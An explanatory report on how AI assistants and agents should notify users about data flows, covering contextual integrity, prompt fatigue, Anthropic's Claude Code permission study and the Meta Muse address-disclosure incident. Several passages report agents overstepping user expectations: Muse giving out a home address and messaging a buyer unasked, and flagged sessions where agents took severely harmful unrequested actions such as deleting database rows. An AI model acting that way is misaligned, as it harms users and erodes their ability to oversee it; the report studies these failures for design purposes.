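# Telling AI assistant users about sensitive data without overloading them

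## What a data event is and why telling users is hard

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that runs on a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), converses with a user and may also act for them. Assistants work better the more they know about a user, so they take in what the user types, any attached files and often the contents of the user's mailbox and calendar. Much of this information is then sent to the company that runs the assistant, to airlines and clinics, and occasionally to strangers. Designers have to decide when the assistant should tell users about this and when it should stop and ask. Users stop reading the reports if the assistant reports every movement of data, but they have no say in where their data goes if it reports none.

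Some assistants only answer questions, while others, called agents, carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, files or a browser. Each request an agent makes to an outside program or service is a tool call. Many assistants also have a memory, which is information about a user that they keep and use in later conversations. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking an agent to book a flight. The agent picks a travel reservation tool, takes the dates and places from the request and the user's name and date of birth from memory, and may ask the user only for a credit card number. The user didn't type their date of birth for this request and may not know that the agent used it.

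### One errand, seven data events

A data event is a moment when an assistant sends, stores, reuses, shares or publishes personal information. Even a small errand involves several. Suppose a user, Ana, asks her assistant to book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for 12 to 15 May, and to move her kidney clinic appointment, which falls on the 13th.

1. *Typed text.* When Ana presses Enter, her message goes to the company that runs the assistant. It gives her travel dates and, in passing, the fact that a kidney clinic treats her.
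2. *An uploaded document.* She attaches the clinic's letter so that the assistant can find the appointment number. The letter also contains her date of birth, her patient number and a diagnosis, which she did not have to type or even look at.
3. *A saved memory.* The assistant records, for later use, that Ana visits the clinic every three months.
4. *A reused memory.* To fill in the airline's form, the assistant retrieves a passport number that Ana gave it last year for another trip.
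5. *Data sent to a third-party tool.* The airline receives the passport number, the hotel her arrival time and card details, and the clinic's booking system her patient number. Each of these tool calls hands information to an organisation other than the assistant's maker.
6. *A conversation kept for training or human review.* The company may hold on to the transcript after the errand is over, to train later models or to let staff check the answers. Nothing need happen on Ana's screen when it does. Training use can be the default: according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta may use the queries that people send to its models unless they turn this off.
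7. *A link made public.* Ana creates a link to the conversation so that a friend can see the flight times. If the link is open to anyone who has it, so is everything she wrote about the clinic.

Ana performs three of these events herself when she types, uploads and creates the link. The other four happen without any action from her, and an interface can easily fail to show them.

People other than Ana also have something at stake, and a notice to her cannot inform them. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) points out that the user of an AI chat is usually both the sender of the information and its subject, but other people become subjects as soon as the user writes about them. Agents involve even more people. In *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, a report for the Associated Press, Grantham-Philips (2026) quotes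 Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, as saying that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads what friends and family sent, although they may never have agreed to it.

### The same fact in two flows

Deciding which data events to mention by how sensitive the information is, so that Ana is warned about health and money but not seat preferences, may not be enough. The reason comes from contextual integrity, the most widely used theory of privacy in this field, which Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, introduced in 2004. She argues that privacy means information flows according to the norms of its context, not that it stays secret. Patients, for example, tell doctors intimate things without any loss of privacy.

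To judge an information flow, you have to specify five parameters. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a study of voice interfaces with older adults, defines them. The subject is the person the information is about, the sender passes it on, and the recipient gets it. The fourth parameter is the type of information. The fifth, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle, is the condition of transfer, such as the recipient keeping the information confidential or the subject consenting. If any of the five changes, the flow is different and has to be judged again.

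When an assistant writes a message for someone else, it is less clear who the sender is. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) treats the user as the sender and the assistant as acting on the user's behalf, with hotel staff as the recipient in one example. Under that convention, Ana's errand produces two flows of the same fact. In the first, the assistant asks the clinic for a new date. In the second, it moves a work meeting to make room for that date and writes the reason in the calendar entry.

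| Parameter | Message to the clinic | Calendar entry |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | Ana |
| Sender | Ana, through the assistant | Ana, through the assistant |
| Recipient | The clinic's booking desk | Every colleague invited to the meeting |
| Type of information | She has a kidney appointment | She has a kidney appointment |
| Condition of transfer | Used to move the appointment, as she asked | None that she set |

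Ana wanted the first flow, but the second reveals her illness to her colleagues. Such mistakes are plausible enough that *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, includes instructions for the agent to work out who will read a text before drafting it. According to the instructions, every invitee, including people outside the organisation, can see a calendar event's description, and medical details don't belong in a family group thread.

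*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) makes the same point with a buyer's home address on an online marketplace. Sharing the address with the delivery team is appropriate when they ask for it after checkout. Sharing it with another shopper who asks during a chat about laptops is inappropriate, as is sharing it with a courier firm's employee who has joined that chat as a shopper and has nothing to deliver. The retailer's marketing team shouldn't receive it after a purchase either, even though the purchase requires a delivery address.

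Ebead and colleagues simulated conversations in which one language model character held a private fact and another tried to get it. In the baseline condition, the holders refused every time when neither the situation nor the asker's role called for the information, and shared it every time with the rightful recipient. They disclosed more to the wrong person when a real process needed the information than to someone with a fitting job but no current reason to ask. Because models played the people, the result does not measure how often humans make these mistakes. It bears more directly on AI agents, which run on the same kind of model and have to answer such requests on their users' behalf.

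The type of information still matters. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reject the view that AI has made categories such as "health data" pointless because it can infer everything from everything. They object to relying on the category alone, since a system can also draw sensitive conclusions from ordinary facts. A request for low-salt meals and a day off every three months, for example, may suggest kidney disease without naming it. The notice "Your assistant shared health information" gives only one of the five parameters. It omits the recipient and the condition under which the information was shared, which are the parameters that differ between the two columns of Ana's table.

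### Notice, choice and control

A notice is anything that tells the user about a data event. A choice is an opportunity to change what happens. Users often get both at once, as in a permission prompt, which stops the task until they allow or refuse something. But either can appear without the other. For example, a status line reading "Sending passport number to the airline" gives notice but no choice, while a training setting four menus deep offers a choice that users haven't been told about.

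Privacy practice on the web combined notice and consent into a single arrangement, in which the company publishes a policy and the user agrees to it. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that clearer policies would not fix this arrangement, because it assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. She proposed rules for each context that limit what a company may collect and pass on, and under what conditions. Applied to assistants, her argument suggests that users should never be asked about some data flows, such as whether to send the clinic's letter to the hotel.

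Notices can still be useful where consent is weak. Someone who learns after the fact that the assistant put a diagnosis in a calendar entry can delete the entry, correct the assistant, complain or stop using it. But the notice has to be clear enough about what happened for the person to act on it, and those options have to work.

How well privacy settings work depends on effective control, meaning how far users' choices determine what happens to their data. Perceived control is how much control users believe they have. Adding switches can increase perceived control without increasing effective control. For example, Grantham-Philips reports that users of OpenAI's "dots", agents that stay active in the background, can turn off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. A user who turns off sharing and assumes the information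 is gone has more perceived control than effective control.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a three-day workshop with thirty experts, sets a demanding standard for human oversight of agents. Whoever is responsible needs the power to intervene, access to what is going on, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and repairing problems. The standard is meant for organisations as much as individuals, but the first two conditions apply directly to Ana, and agents make both hard to meet. She may see only the final output, "Flight booked, appointment moved", several tool calls after the disclosure that matters, when the airline already has the data.

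### Two kinds of permission that fit agents badly

Phone makers faced a version of this problem first and settled on two ways of asking users for permission. With install-time permission, an app requests access once, when the user adds it, to everything it will need. With runtime permission, an app requests access to something, such as the phone's location, when it first tries to use it. Wu and colleagues argue that neither carries over well to agents.

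Install-time permission depends on knowing in advance what an app will access. The maker of a torch app can list this, and the user can read the list and decide. An agent works out its steps while it is running, partly from what its tools return, so no such list exists when the user sets it up. When Ana installed her assistant, nobody could have told her that it would one day send a patient number to a clinic's booking system. Tools add to the uncertainty, because a badly written or malicious travel tool may request a passport number for a domestic flight that does not need one, and a request for "relevant user data" does not specify what the language model should include. A permission broad enough to cover all these cases in advance would barely limit what the agent could share.

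Asking at each access removes the guesswork but interrupts the user too often. Runtime permission works tolerably on a phone because an app requests only a handful of resources, while the user is already tapping through its screens. Ana's errand involves far more. Suppose the airline needs her name, date of birth, passport number and card; the hotel needs her name, arrival time and card; and the clinic needs her name, patient number and preferred date. The assistant then updates her calendar. That makes eleven prompts for a job she delegated so she wouldn't have to do it herself. Wu and colleagues call constant interruption incompatible with the automation that agents are meant to provide. They also cite earlier research in which voice assistant users wanted control but disliked frequent prompts. People who face too many prompts also tend to approve more than they should, so the extra questions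 may not even protect them.

Wu and colleagues accept that install-time permission still suits connecting an account, where the user has only one question to answer, such as whether the agent may log in to their calendar. Asking at the moment of access also remains reasonable for rare and serious steps. The difficulty is with the many routine disclosures that fall between these two cases, most of which are harmless.

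A company can't solve this by writing one rule for everybody either. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) consider a rule that allows agents to send passport details only to recognised airlines. It would frustrate a customer of a specialist travel agency, and it would still expose someone who never wants an agent to send their passport number anywhere. The two researchers tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that the products tended to either prompt users frequently or offer little transparency and control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and they found no way to give approval in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they could not set a permission policy for the browser.

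### The Muse incident

Meta's designers knew about this dilemma when the company launched Muse, a personal agent for the general public, in September 2026. Executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action can start approving by reflex, which undermines safety. They therefore had Muse seek approval for more sensitive actions and proceed with lower-risk ones the user had already authorised. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised a check with the user before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a complete record of the agent's actions. A separate program, Sentinel, sits between Muse and the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel checks whether an existing policy authorises an outgoing action and asks the user only if none does.

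Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day a stranger was standing outside his house late at night. Grantham-Philips reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse had agreed to a deal, given the buyer his home address for the pickup and, when the buyer arrived, sent "Yep, I'm here!" from his account.

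Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted on 28 September that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones he had given. David Singleton of Meta said at the time that when the company checked similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked properly for permission. By mid-October Robb had learned the cause. He had granted Muse "always allow" permissions when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered a pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before giving out the address or accepting an offer.

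If SiliconANGLE's account of Sentinel is right, the prompt was probably missing because the system found a permission and went ahead, not because it malfunctioned. Robb had less effective control than he thought from the day he set the agent up, but he saw no sign of this until the buyer was at the door.

Contextual integrity identifies the fault more precisely than "Muse leaked an address" does. The recipient and the type of information were both ordinary for a sale, because a buyer who has agreed to collect a keyboard needs to know where to go. But the transfer lacked a condition, which is that the seller knows who is coming and when, and has agreed to it. "Always allow" offered no way to set that condition. Robb set it afterwards, when he told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him first.

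## How repeated prompts wear out attention

If Ana's assistant asked before every disclosure, she would answer eleven prompts to book one trip and move one appointment. How much the prompts protect her depends on whether she is still reading carefully at the eleventh prompt and during her next errand. Research on security warnings, phone permissions and office work gives three reasons she may read them badly. Habituation is the decline in attention to a stimulus that keeps returning without consequence. Consent fatigue is approving requests without weighing them because there have been too many. Interruption can cause harm even with a single prompt, because it arrives while the user is thinking about something else. Designers have to address each problem differently. For example, varying the look of a prompt may slow habituation, but it does little for a user who has decided that reading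 prompts isn't worth the effort.

### Habituation

Habituation happens before people make any decision about a warning. According to the theory behind Vance, Jenkins and colleagues' *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model, and if they look alike, people rely on the model and pay less attention to the new warning. Using brain scans, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the visual processing centres dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

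Vance and colleagues scanned 15 participants with functional MRI, which measures brain activity, on each of the five days of a working week while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Each day the participants saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half appeared in four variations, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Brain responses and eye fixations (the points where the gaze rests) both declined within each session and from day to day. Participants made an average of 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. It declined more slowly for the warnings that changed their appearance.

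Hardly anyone sees 160 warnings in half an hour outside a laboratory. People who look less at a familiar warning may also still recognise it and respond correctly. The team therefore ran a field experiment that measured what people did. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps every weekday on their own Android phones. They used an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. Participants were told to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. They had to pass a quiz on these rules and could lose course credit for reviewing too many dangerous apps. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

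At the start, participants rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%. Each additional warning had a small effect, multiplying the odds of a rejection by about 0.973 in the researchers' statistical model. But an average participant saw about 71 warnings, which together multiplied the odds by roughly 0.15. That reduced odds of about eight to one in favour of rejecting a risky app to little better than even. A designer who tests the effect of one more prompt will find almost no harm, and may keep adding prompts until users miss nearly half of what matters. Ana's errand alone would produce more than twice as many prompts as these participants saw in a day.

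Participants may also have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, because nothing bad happened to those who installed a risky app. Researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. Vance and colleagues reply that neither group suffered any consequences, yet participants whose warnings kept changing still rejected 76% of risky apps at the end, compared with 55% for those whose warnings stayed the same. That difference is good evidence of habituation. The fall from 87% to 76% among participants with changing warnings could come from either habituation or the crying wolf effect. An assistant's users will probably experience both, because most of the prompts they see will also come before something harmless.

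### Consent fatigue

A habituated user barely notices a prompt, while a fatigued user may know what it is for but approves it anyway because there have been too many to consider. The best-known study of how people treat permission requests is Felt, Ha and colleagues' *Android Permissions* (2012). Android phones then listed an app's permissions at installation, and users could only accept them all or cancel.

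In an online survey of 308 Android users, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate their concern for security, so the researchers also watched 25 users install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security. They excluded one inexperienced participant. Of the other 24, four looked at the permissions, ten didn't look but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know about the list.

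Three of the ten participants who knew about the permission list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant had worried about apps that could see her location, but gradually stopped worrying because so many apps asked for it. About 90% of apps showed a permission warning at the time, so users could learn almost nothing from a warning about whether a particular app was unusual.

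These accounts are the study's most direct evidence of fatigue, but they come from very few people. The ten participants who had never noticed the list can't have grown tired of it. Many people would also have gained little from reading the list. Only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allow an app to do. One permission, listed under "Services that cost you money", let an app place phone calls. Almost as many respondents thought it let the app charge their credit card as chose the correct answer.

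The participants generally took some care when installing apps. In the laboratory, 88% of them read user reviews before choosing an app, and some had learned from reviews why an app needed a certain permission. A fifth could describe in detail a time they had cancelled an installation because of permissions. They focused on information that helped them decide, and the permission list didn't help most of them do that.

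AI agents prompt users far more often than an app store did. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Practitioners checked an agent's actions more or less closely depending on the consequences, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and time pressure. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue, as a stable preference. A system that learns from such approvals could mistake a tired user's clicks for instructions.

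Some users turn off the prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing access to files. It describes how frequent prompts lead users to approve everything blindly or switch on a mode in which the agent runs unchecked. Figures for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest that this is common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that the agent runs on their computer. Too many prompts can therefore protect users less than a few would.

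### The cost of interruption

Even a prompt that the user reads carefully is a burden, because it interrupts something else. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people, most of them students, play the role of a human resources manager answering emails. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question every two minutes. Not counting the time spent on the questions, participants finished in a little over 20 minutes when interrupted and almost 23 minutes when not. They made no more errors when interrupted and wrote slightly shorter emails. But they rated their stress at more than 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 in the quiet round, and reported more frustration and effort. A product team that measured only speed and errors would miss these effects. Questions related to the emails were as disruptive as unrelated ones,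 so a prompt may be a burden even when it concerns the task the user is working on.

How much an interruption disrupts people also depends on when it comes. Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, used changes in pupil size to find the points in three computer tasks where people's mental workload was lowest and highest. In document editing, for example, a good moment to interrupt is after the last correction and before saving, while a bad one is when the person has placed the cursor and is about to type. They then interrupted 12 people with a short reading task. Participants took an average of 2.06 seconds to resume work after an interruption at the best moment, 5.66 seconds after one at a random moment and 6.69 seconds after one at the worst moment.

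The random condition did almost as badly as the worst one. An assistant that asks whenever it needs an answer ignores what the user is doing, so its timing will often be poor. But the experiment was small, and the differences in annoyance between well-timed and badly timed interruptions fell just short of statistical significance.

An interruption that delays people by seconds in the laboratory can delay them by minutes at work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, recorded the computer use of 27 employees for two weeks. Those who switched to their email after an alert took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left. They often used the break to read and write other messages, so a permission prompt that needs one click should delay people much less. But people who have delegated a job to an agent may well be busy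 with other work when the prompt appears, and it then interrupts that work.

Turning off notifications doesn't always save attention, because people who worry about missing something will go and look. In a later study, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked users to turn off their email notifications, and some then checked their email more often. Users knew that notifications distracted them but highly valued the awareness they gave.

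Interrupting people also affects how they answer a prompt. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good?*, studied people who had to respond to a security message in the middle of another task. Brain scans showed much less activity in the medial temporal lobe, which people need for recalling facts, than when the message was their only task. The size of the reduction predicted whether they would disregard the message. When the message came immediately after the other task, activity was about as high as when there was no other task. The researchers recommend better timing for messages that are important but can wait. Many of an agent's questions can be delayed only if the agent pauses, so a designer may have to choose between a slower agent and worse answers from users.

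### One dangerous command among routine ones

Most of these studies predate AI agents. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published the largest test of how people review an agent's requests. Claude Code had been asking users to approve commands before it ran them, and Anthropic wanted to know how well users reviewed those commands compared with an automated check it was about to make the default.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

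Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Random error can't explain a result this low, because with this many testers the margin is only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to say how well the result carries over to ordinary users. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and they may have assumed, correctly, that a command in a test environment couldn't hurt anyone. Both would make them more careless than someone working on their own files. But people may also take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them.

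Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severely harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. So users do let serious mistakes through in their own projects. But the figure doesn't measure how often this happens, because it covers only flagged sessions and leaves out harmful actions that users refused.

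Anthropic also had a product to justify, since the study appeared in the announcement of the new default. The study compared the automated check with people clicking through prompts as they usually do, and a careful reviewer would be harder to beat. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that switching to the automated check was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action by hand.

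The decline from 17% to 5% fits what Vance and colleagues found over three weeks, but it is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks. Anthropic does not say how it decided when each tester would see the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly also got through more prompts, they may have made up more of the group tested after 50 prompts, which would explain some of the decline without habituation.

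Repetition also explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in the session. Some may have brought habits from other software, and others may not have understood the command. Participants in the app store experiment, who had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject, started with an 87% success rate. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but the gap suggests that knowing what to look for may matter at least as much as the number of prompts. Fewer prompts alone would probably not have made Anthropic's testers good reviewers.

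### What a 97% approval rate means

Outside the experiment, Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show how well people catch dangerous requests. Suppose that five of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. Someone who reviews every prompt perfectly will approve 99.5% of them, and someone who never reads any will approve 100%. Someone who approves every harmless request but catches dangerous ones as rarely as Anthropic's testers did will approve about 99.9%. The protection these three people provide ranges from complete to none, but their approval rates differ by at most half a percentage point. The real users' 97% approval rate is lower than the perfect reviewer's in this example, presumably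 because people also refuse requests that are merely unnecessary or unwanted.

Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier post put it at 93%, so refusals seem to have fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have improved, or the people using it may have changed. To measure attention, a designer has to know which requests users should have refused. The planted command was one such request, so the 13.6% figure is much more informative than the 97%.

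### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate at which they reject individual permission requests. So the same users don't approve everything Claude Code asks them to.

Several differences between a plan and a command could explain this. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so it comes up less often and more depends on it. It describes the work in terms of the user's goal, so users can compare it with what they wanted. The purpose of a single command may be clear only to someone who has followed the previous steps, and its text may not reveal its effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an ordinary-looking command builds a program but also runs a hidden script that reads the user's security keys. Even an attentive user would have no reason to refuse it. A plan also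 tends to arrive before the work begins, when the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a permission prompt may interrupt something else.

By this reasoning, Ana would be more likely to object to a plan that included "tell your colleagues why the meeting is moving" than to the ninth of eleven prompts, asking permission to update a calendar entry. She would recognise the mistake because the plan describes it as telling other people something.

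However, the 39% doesn't prove that people are better at catching dangers in plans. Users mostly have reasons unrelated to safety for rejecting a plan, such as that it misunderstands the request, proposes too much work or uses a method they dislike. Sending a plan back is also a normal way to improve it, and plans may be wrong more often than commands are. In addition, people who ask an agent for a plan have chosen to review one, while everyone who hasn't turned off permission prompts gets them. A fair test would plant the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then compare how many in each group noticed. Anthropic reports no such test. Its figures show that users will engage with a request when they have an opinion about the answer, which is a reason to try larger and more meaningful requests but not evidence that such requests are safer.

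### How much the design of a warning can do

How much attention users pay to a warning depends partly on the warning itself. In a 2013 study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that the share of people who clicked through varied considerably between warnings. The rates would have been much closer if people ignored all warnings alike.

Experiments that change one feature at a time support the same conclusion. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position at random. Another experiment varied how often people saw a dialog box before its message changed. Showing it more often cut the share who immediately noticed the change to about a third. But design doesn't always help. A 2011 comparison of several browser warnings about insecure connections found no significant differences, because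 people responded poorly to all of them.

The app store experiment gives the best estimate of how much changing a warning's appearance can help over time. The researchers made 16 versions of the permission warning, half of them animated, and rotated them in sets of four so that participants wouldn't get used to any one set. After three weeks, this made a difference of 21 percentage points, but it only slowed the decline.

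An assistant would probably gain less from the same technique. Participants in the experiment knew which four permissions to reject, so they only had to look at the warning to answer correctly. Someone who doesn't understand what a request will do can look at it for longer and still approve it. More than a third of the warnings in the experiment also contained something that participants should have refused. If nearly all of an assistant's requests are harmless, a prompt that changes colour or jiggles each time will mostly draw attention to requests that don't need it, and it will interrupt the user every time.

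## Deciding whether to prevent, record, signal or ask

A designer can respond to a data event in four ways. They can prevent it, so the information never moves. They can allow it and keep a silent record, an entry in a log the user can open later. They can show an indicator, such as an icon or a status line, that stays visible without interrupting. Or they can stop the task with a permission prompt. Prompts demand the most attention, so it makes sense to use them last. The designer first removes every event the task can do without, then sorts the rest by how sensitive the information is, who receives it, whether the effects are reversible and whether the user would expect the event.

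### Removing the event

Many data events happen only because software collects more than it needs. A fare search needs dates and cities, but an assistant that remembers Ana's details may also send her name and date of birth. If it leaves them out, the search works just as well and she doesn't need to be told anything. Some tasks also work with made-up values. Wu and colleagues asked roughly 200 people what they would let an agent share. Participants withheld a child's name 65% of the time, more often than passport details (54%). The researchers suggest that a dummy name would sometimes be enough.

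Another way is to keep the processing on the user's device. Chromium's *You Probably Don't Need a Permission Prompt*, design guidance from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the example of a website that wants to use the fonts on a visitor's computer. The full list of fonts can be used to recognise that computer on later visits, a risk few visitors would guess. If the browser draws the font menu itself, the site receives only the visitor's choice of font. An assistant could treat the clinic's letter the same way. Software on Ana's phone would find the appointment number and send only that, so her diagnosis would stay on the phone.

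In the font example, the visitor gives permission by choosing the font, without answering a separate question. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, looked for ways people could give apps access to a camera, or to data in other apps, without being disrupted. A file picker does this well, because someone attaching a letter has to choose the file anyway, and that choice shows exactly which file the app may have. Chromium argues that people welcome a picker for Bluetooth devices, although it takes more effort than a yes-or-no prompt, because choosing a device is a natural part of pairing one. It gives no figures, but Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, cite a finding by Roesner's group that controls of this kind matched what users expected about privacy and security.

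A picker protects Ana only if the app can't imitate or bypass it. The operating system therefore has to draw it, and the language model should receive only the chosen file. A picker also works only when the user is present. Ana may not know where the letter is, and she may have asked the assistant to find it. Chromium's alternative is to limit access to one occasion, an approximate location or a single item. Ana's assistant could search only messages from the clinic, and only until it has moved the appointment.

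### When a prompt is justified

A designer could put a prompt in front of each remaining event, but Chromium gives four reasons why this has worked badly on the web. Websites control when a prompt appears and often show it as soon as the page loads, before visitors know what the request is for. Most capabilities are hard to explain. People think about what they want to do rather than the technical access it requires. A prompt that interrupts someone has little room for detail. Chromium links all four reasons to contextual integrity, because the person answering usually lacks some of the facts needed to judge the flow of information.

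Chromium's guidance accepts prompts under three conditions. First, users must be able to judge whether the access is useful to them, for instance by weighing sharing their location against typing a postcode. According to Chromium, one sign of a useful question is that some people reasonably refuse while others agree. This sign can mislead when a prompt is meant to catch something rare. If one payment request in 200 is fraudulent, nearly everyone should agree to pay, but the prompt may still be worth showing.

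The second condition is that the possible abuse must be obvious. In Chromium's interviews, people understood how a site could misuse notifications, location, the camera or the microphone. An agent's access to a calendar is harder to judge. Ana knows that the assistant will see her appointments, but the harm in her errand comes from it telling her colleagues about one of them.

Third, users must be able to see when the access is in use. This is easy with a microphone, because recording lasts long enough for users to notice an indicator. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* (2026) describes an indicator for agents, a chip at the top of the phone's screen that users can't dismiss while the agent is running. But sending a passport number takes a fraction of a second, and the chip looks the same before and after. For such events, a record is more useful than an indicator if it contains enough detail.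 Google also plans a history of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the last 24 hours. Ana could see there that her assistant had opened the calendar, but not that it had written about her kidneys in it.

The prompt "Send this message to these six colleagues?" does well on all three conditions if it shows the message, while "Allow access to your mailbox?" does badly on the first two. When a permission is this hard to explain, Chromium advises designers to consider changing the capability instead of asking users to accept its risks.

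### A procedure from the smartphone era

In 2012, each phone platform used a single method for all its permission requests. Android listed its 124 permissions at installation, while iOS asked about two of them, each when an app tried to use it. Felt and colleagues proposed choosing a method for each permission separately. The designer works through five questions in order and stops at the first one that determines which method to use.

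1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused the permission, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Did the user start the action? If so, build the permission into a control that the user has to operate anyway, such as a photo picker or a send button.
4. Can the user alter the action? If so, use a control here too, such as a screen for editing a calendar entry before the app adds it.
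5. Does the action have to work later, without the user's immediate approval? If not, show a prompt. If so, ask at installation.

The researchers applied this to 83 smartphone permissions, after surveying 3,115 phone users about which abuses they considered minor. Of these permissions, 55% could be granted automatically, 23% could be built into controls, 16% needed prompts and 6% needed a warning at installation. In 20 popular free iPhone apps, users would have seen an average of 0.25 prompts per app and never more than one. Automatic grants came with a record, so that someone whose wallpaper had changed could see which app was responsible and change it back. The researchers did not test whether people would answer the few remaining prompts more carefully.

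The procedure needs changes before it will work for agents. Its first question suits phone settings, but an assistant's riskiest events are disclosures, which nobody can undo. The third is ambiguous because Ana started the errand but not the individual tool calls. An agent is also meant to work while its user is busy elsewhere, so under the fifth question many of its actions would need advance permission, which Felt and colleagues considered the last resort. Matt Robb's "always allow" setting for Muse was this kind of permission.

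### Four things to sort by

People's preferences depend on both how sensitive the data is and who receives it. Wu and colleagues' participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance. Within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving the calendar and 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, where the agent was fetching passport scans and visas. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) asked 80 older adults how comfortable they were with different uses of their data. Their comfort depended on the type of data, on who would use or receive it, and on the combination of the two, so ranking data types alone would miss some of their preferences. They were slightly more comfortable with the assistant using their data than with sharing it with clinicians or care partners, but they rated the assistant's use a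 day after they rated the sharing and may have become more used to it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of agent action based on reversibility. Under its default policy, an agent may take actions that change nothing outside itself. It may also take actions it can fully undo, provided it tells the user afterwards. If a further step could put things right at a known cost, the agent should ask first or use a budget the user has approved. If recovery would need another person or an outside process, it should ask every time. It should never take irreversible actions without explicit authorisation.

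Waghmare and Sufi class any intended disclosure to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) explains that cancelling a tool call doesn't remove data that someone has already copied. It recommends describing "undo" by its consequences and requiring stronger review before actions that are harder to repair.

Sorting actions by reversibility alone would still mean asking far too often. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count when their system would have stopped to ask the user. It asked about everything the agent couldn't fully restore, and about most ways of sending data out once the agent had read some. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 successful runs among them would have finished without a prompt.

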